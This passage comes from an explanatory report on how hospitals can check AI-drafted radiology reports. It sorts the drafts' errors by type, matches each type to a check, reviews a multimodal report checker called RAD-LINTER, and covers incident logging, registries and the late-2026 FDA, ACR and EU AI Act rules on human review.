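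A small overlap between human and model errors does not guarantee that the radiologist will catch the model's errors, because a radiologist who has seen the output is no longer reading independently. The four cancers in Bernstein's experiment were easy to detect, and readers missed them in only 2.7% of unaided readings. When the label was "normal", they missed up to a third.

Agreement rates are even less informative about overlap. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports on 32,501 CT scans that radiologists read with an Aidoc tool for detecting clots in the lungs. The radiologists and the tool agreed on 98% of the scans, and the tool was right in 23% of the disagreements. The tool was therefore right and the radiologist wrong on roughly 150 scans, and the reverse was true on roughly 500. Any errors they shared are counted as agreements in the 98%,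 along with the scans they both read correctly.

The hospital in the worked example can measure the overlap between the model's misses and a radiologist's from data it already has, because its three panel radiologists read every film without seeing the model's report. Suppose one of them missed 48 of the 320 reference findings (15%). If those misses were independent of the model's 80, about 12 findings would be on both lists, and this radiologist would catch 85% of what the model misses. If 30 findings are on both lists, the radiologist would catch only 62%, and could catch even fewer after reading the model's draft. This estimate may also be too high, because the reference omits findings that the model and all three radiologists missed.

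## Arranging the checks: what each error category calls for

Radiologists who edit drafts fail to correct a large share of both missed and false findings, so a department also needs other checks. Each catches only some kinds of error.

| Error | Measure | Main cost | How the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist notes findings before seeing the draft, and the hospital publishes sensitivity for each finding | Reading time | Model and radiologist miss the same finding |
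| Omission after a narrow request | A second pass with an open request | One more run and some false alerts | The second model can't detect the finding either |
| Fabrication | Software confirms that the image arrived, and testers swap images for each finding | Expert-checked films for the swaps | The model uses the image for some findings only |
| Over-reading | Software compares the report with a separate image classifier | False alerts | The classifier mistakes the same look-alike |
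| Wrong place or side | The model marks the region it describes | A few seconds per finding | A missed finding has no mark |
| Unstable answer | Repeated runs | Computing time | A stock phrase recurs in every run |
| Error taken from an earlier report | A second draft from the image alone | One more run and false alerts | The earlier report was right and the image unclear |
| Contradiction within the report | A text checker | Seconds per report | A coherent but wrong report passes |

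**Under-reading.** Bernstein's readers missed many more cancers after a false "normal" than they did unaided, which is the main reason to look at the images before the draft. The experiment didn't test that order, so the benefit is an inference. Drafts saved 29 seconds per study at Northwestern, so a radiologist who spends longer than that on notes before opening the draft loses the whole saving. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a press release from a company that develops drafting software, reports a larger saving, 49% of reporting time in a pilot study. It also reports that the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged over 14 important findings. A radiologist who reads the images first would still see those findings in the draft, but might hurry the first look because a draft is coming, or drop a correct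 finding when the draft contradicts it.

If there isn't time to read every film first, published sensitivity for each finding shows where to concentrate. An overall accuracy figure won't do, since two of Kale and Bajwa's models never detected a pneumothorax. The number of positive films needed to estimate a sensitivity $s$ to within a margin $e$ is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{e^2}$$

For a sensitivity of 75% and a margin of 10 percentage points, $n$ is 72. A hospital that sees the finding in 1% of its studies would need about 7,200 consecutive studies to collect 72 cases, so several hospitals will have to pool their cases for rare findings.

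**Omissions after a narrow request.** The easiest remedy is to ask for all significant findings. Where the request has to stay narrow, a second model can look for what the first left out. Shin's checker caught all 24 omissions but raised alerts on 3 of 24 clean cases. At that rate, a department with 200 clean reports a day would get about 25 false alerts. The checker worked from written descriptions, so it could catch far fewer omissions on actual scans.

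**Fabrication.** Before the model runs, ordinary software can confirm that an image is attached, that it isn't blank, and that its label gives the right patient and body part. This costs almost nothing per report. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, encourages manufacturers to show which images or text the software used and explain why it rejected any others. A hospital can ask for this information in its contract.

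The image swaps described earlier, which test whether the answer depends on the image, belong in an audit before adoption and after each model update. Swapping the film once for every live report works less well, because a single swap misses most of the findings that a model reports at random. If the model reports an effusion on 20% of films without one, a single swap would also wrongly cast doubt on a fifth of the real effusions.

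**Over-reading.** The radiologist needs a reason to doubt a finding that is based on something visible in the image. Drawing a box around the finding doesn't give them one, since Bernstein's readers still accepted most of the false alarms that were boxed. A separate image classifier might help, as in the software described next. But the same skin fold or rib crossing may fool the classifier too, so for a finding that would lead to surgery or a biopsy, it is safer to have a second radiologist read the image without seeing the draft.

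**Wrong place or side.** If the model marks the region it describes, software can compare the mark with the sentence. A mark on the left half of a standard chest film should go with a finding on the patient's right. This check would catch a report in which the mark is correct and the wording is wrong. It would miss errors where both are wrong in the same way, as might happen with GPT-5.1. Marks don't help with Kim and Mansfield's kind of location error, a finding missed at the edge of the image. A list of commonly missed areas, like the one Chin and colleagues compiled from their hospital's cases, works better for those errors.

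**Unstable answers.** The software can repeat the request four more times and flag any finding that reappears at most once. This rule catches 82% of the findings that the model writes at random in 20% of runs, and flags only 0.4% of those it reports in 90% of runs. Flagging every finding that is missing from even one repeat would raise the second figure to about a third, which is too high. The radiologist spends no time on this check until a flag appears. The check will miss a fabrication that the model writes in every run.

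**Errors taken from an earlier report.** Harrison.ai's software analyses the current image together with earlier images, the clinical history and earlier reports. This is closer to how radiologists work, but it exposes the model to misleading text. In Lee and colleagues' tests, such text turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Comparing the report with a second draft made from the image alone would flag findings that the text added or removed. Many of these would be false alerts, because a good history often settles what an unclear shadow is.

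**Contradictions.** Software that reads only the text can catch a conclusion that doesn't match the findings. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which the language model Qwen3 checked 95,582 reports, 4.6% of which contained an internal error. Qwen3's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99, and it took 5.8 seconds per report, while radiologists took about a minute. The published F1 score of 0.94 implies that about one flag in ten was false. As Yesil points out, a report that is coherent but misreads the scan would pass.

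### Software that compares a report with image evidence

A checker that reads only the report can't detect an effusion that the report never mentions. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (November 2026), Cheng, Wen and Lu describe software that might, called RAD-LINTER. An existing image classifier gives each film a score for each of nine findings. Cheng, Wen and Lu fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,816 examples. It reads the report and the scores, but not the image, and flags any disagreement.

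The researchers compared it with a rule-based checker that looks for the name of a finding and for nearby words of negation or doubt. Both systems received the same reports and scores, so the comparison measures only how well each one reads the report. To make sure a checker needed both inputs, they paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores from other patients. Every report and every set of scores appeared in both a matching and a conflicting pair, so a checker that used only one input would get half the answers right.

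| Measure | RAD-LINTER (%) | Rule-based checker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First test set, accuracy | 98.5 | 80.5 |
| First test set, conflicting pairs flagged | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| First test set, matching pairs wrongly flagged | 0.6 | 24.4 |
| First test set, accuracy on omissions | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Second test set, accuracy | 93.4 | 75.3 |

Both systems scored lower on the second test set. It included reports that two automatic labelling programs had interpreted differently, but it also had more hedged wording, so we can't tell from the study what made it harder. The row on omissions is the most useful for a hospital. The simple rules did as well as the language model when a finding had a high score but the report denied it or didn't mention it. The language model did better on hedged wording and on findings that the report affirmed, so its advantage matters more for false findings than for misses.

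Half of the test pairs conflicted, which would be a very high rate in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports conflict with the scores. At the first test set's rates, RAD-LINTER would correctly flag about 49 reports and wrongly flag about 6, while the rule-based checker would wrongly flag about 230. At its accuracy on the second set, assuming the same error rate for conflicting and non-conflicting reports, RAD-LINTER would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag 63.

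Even a correct flag means only that the report and the classifier disagree, and the classifier may be the one that is wrong. The labels came from software, and no radiologist checked them. The first test set also had no pneumothorax cases, and three-quarters of it concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis. Cheng and colleagues changed the training method after their first version scored 51–59% on that test set, so the final scores may somewhat overstate the software's performance. They propose to test it next on films paired with the films' own reports and to have radiologists judge the flags. A hospital should wait for those results before relying on the software.

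### Peer learning and registries after adoption

Models are updated, and patients and scanners change, so an error classification made before adoption goes out of date. Many departments already hold peer learning meetings, where radiologists discuss errors to learn from them. The American College of Radiology advises practices to use their peer learning programmes to review complications and adverse events that may be related to AI.

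Such a file would contain few over-calls, for the same reason that Kim and Mansfield's did. A random sample corrects for this. If the hospital in the worked example had radiologists read 50 random studies a month without seeing the drafts, it would collect about 80 reference findings. The hospital could then estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points from one month's findings, and to within 3 from a year's. The monthly estimate would be precise enough to detect a serious failure after an update, but not a gradual decline.

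The American College of Radiology (ACR) also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that tracks AI products in clinical use. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit the AI's results, the radiologists' reports, scan details and patient demographics. A language model extracts the findings from each report, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the skull, and the registry calculates how often the AI and the report agree. Participation costs between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of sites and radiologists, plus a one-time $500 fee for hospitals new to the ACR's registries.

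The *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes monthly dashboards that compare a hospital's agreement rate for each product with the national rate. If disagreements increase, the hospital has to extract the cases and work out the cause itself. Neither document describes a field for the type of error. A simple first step would be to split the disagreements into findings that only the AI reported and findings that only the radiologist reported, since Assess-AI already has both sets of results. RADPEER, the peer review scale described earlier, records how far a reviewer disagrees with a report, but not the type of error.

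Agreement is also a poor measure for draft reports, because the radiologist's report starts as the model's draft. In the worked example, the model found 240 of 320 findings and added 60 unsupported ones, a true sensitivity of 75% and precision of 80%. Suppose that radiologists restore 38% of the misses and remove 49% of the false findings, the rates in the mammography study. They would restore about 30 findings and leave about 31 false ones in place. Measured against the signed reports, the model's sensitivity would be

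$$\frac{240+31}{240+31+30} \approx 90\%$$

and its precision would be 271 out of 300, also 90%. Every error that a radiologist passes on counts as agreement, so the less carefully radiologists check, the better the model looks. A registry for draft reports would need a sample of independent readings.

The American College of Radiology also suggests tracking how often each user overrides or changes the AI's output. In the worked example, the 200 drafts contained 140 errors, so a radiologist who changed findings in only five drafts almost certainly left most of the errors uncorrected.

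### Logging an error so that its category survives

An incident report that reads "AI error, fracture missed" can't be classified later. The most important thing to keep is the draft as the model wrote it, before anyone edited it. If the signed report leaves out a fracture, the model may have missed it, or the model may have reported it and the radiologist deleted it. Only the original draft distinguishes the two. An entry might look like this:

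| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model's sentence | "No acute bony abnormality" |
| Signed sentence | Unchanged |
| Reference | CT two days later shows a fracture of the left seventh rib |
| Visible on the original film | Yes, according to two radiologists who read it blind |
| Outcome label | Under-reading |
| Other findings in the draft | Nodule in the right upper lobe |
| Tests | Asked directly, the model answers "yes"; it also does so on 2 of 20 similar films without a fracture |
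| Cause | Not established |
| Harm to this patient | Minor |
| Inputs | One frontal film, no history, no earlier scans |
| Model version and request | Recorded automatically |
| How the error came to light | Later scan |

The outcome and the cause need separate fields, because otherwise someone who sees the nodule will enter "satisfaction of search" as the cause. The entry shows that another finding was present, so a tester can later remove the nodule from the film and rerun the model. This works only if the hospital has kept the inputs, the exact request and access to the same model version. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American College of Radiology wrote that hospitals must record version updates in the monitoring database. The last field matters for counting, since an error rate can be calculated from a random sample but not from complaints.

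### Rules in late 2026

None of the main US and EU documents on human review asks for errors by type.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it expects of the reviewing radiologist | Errors by type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Current, nonbinding | To review, revise and finalise summaries that software writes from the radiologist's own findings | No |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Comments closed on October 19 | Nothing yet | Not among its question categories |
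| American College of Radiology practice parameter | Approved in 2026, advisory | To be able to read the images unaided and to judge whether the output is right | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028 | To understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and override it when necessary | No |

US law treats software that analyses medical images for diagnosis as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on January 29, 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that proposes a summary with a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. Software that also analyses the image to produce the findings remains under FDA oversight. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey,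 in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the previous version of the guidance would have regulated the first kind too.

The FDA's distinction is therefore similar to radiology's division between perceptual and interpretive errors. Developers need authorisation to sell software that can miss or invent a finding in an image. But software that can only misinterpret a radiologist's findings may reach the clinic without that review, which leaves the radiologist as the main safeguard against its errors.

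General drafting software has not yet passed FDA review. The agency has given at least three such products breakthrough designations, which speed up development and review but do not permit sale. Cognita received its designation in March (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc received one in June for software that covers more than 100 chest X-ray findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), and Harrison.ai announced its own in November. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* describes the company's drafting software as investigational and notes that only 16% of designated devices have ever received authorisation. The FDA has cleared a narrower product, DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software, which analyses the images and generates a report but leaves the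 final assessment to the radiologist, according to Healthcare Dive.

Manufacturers have argued that the radiologist's review makes some of the FDA's review unnecessary. In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket review under certain conditions, arguing in part that radiologists readily detect changes in a device that affect its safety. The FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that a wrong output may cause harm before the true diagnosis is known. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy.

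The same decision comes closest to regulating by error category. The FDA insisted that software for detecting lesions and software for diagnosing them need different evaluation methods. A VLM that drafts reports does both, so by this reasoning its developer should test detection and diagnosis separately.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper grades risk by how strongly the software directs the user and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Those consequences differ between a missed pneumothorax and an invented one, so a developer would need separate error rates for missed and invented findings to apply the second criterion properly. But the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Its 26 questions cover risk, premarket evaluation, monitoring after sale, shared files on foundation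 models, and agentic AI, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

**Professional guidance.** The ACR's council approved the practice parameter at its 2026 annual meeting. It recommends that only people who can accurately judge the output use imaging AI, and it advises against storing AI output permanently until such a person has incorporated it into the normal report. It holds practices and their physicians responsible for the care they give. For VLMs without FDA authorisation, it recommends additional oversight, possibly including an ethics board and a legal review. It includes no instruction for radiologists to read the images before the draft, and no maximum acceptable error rate. It does call for practices to agree on performance measures before they test a product locally, and a hospital could use sensitivity and false-positive rates for each finding.

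Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the hospital, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale.

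An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 15 will also require providers to state their systems' accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. A provider could satisfy that wording with a single overall figure, so a hospital that wants sensitivity for each finding should ask for it in the contract.
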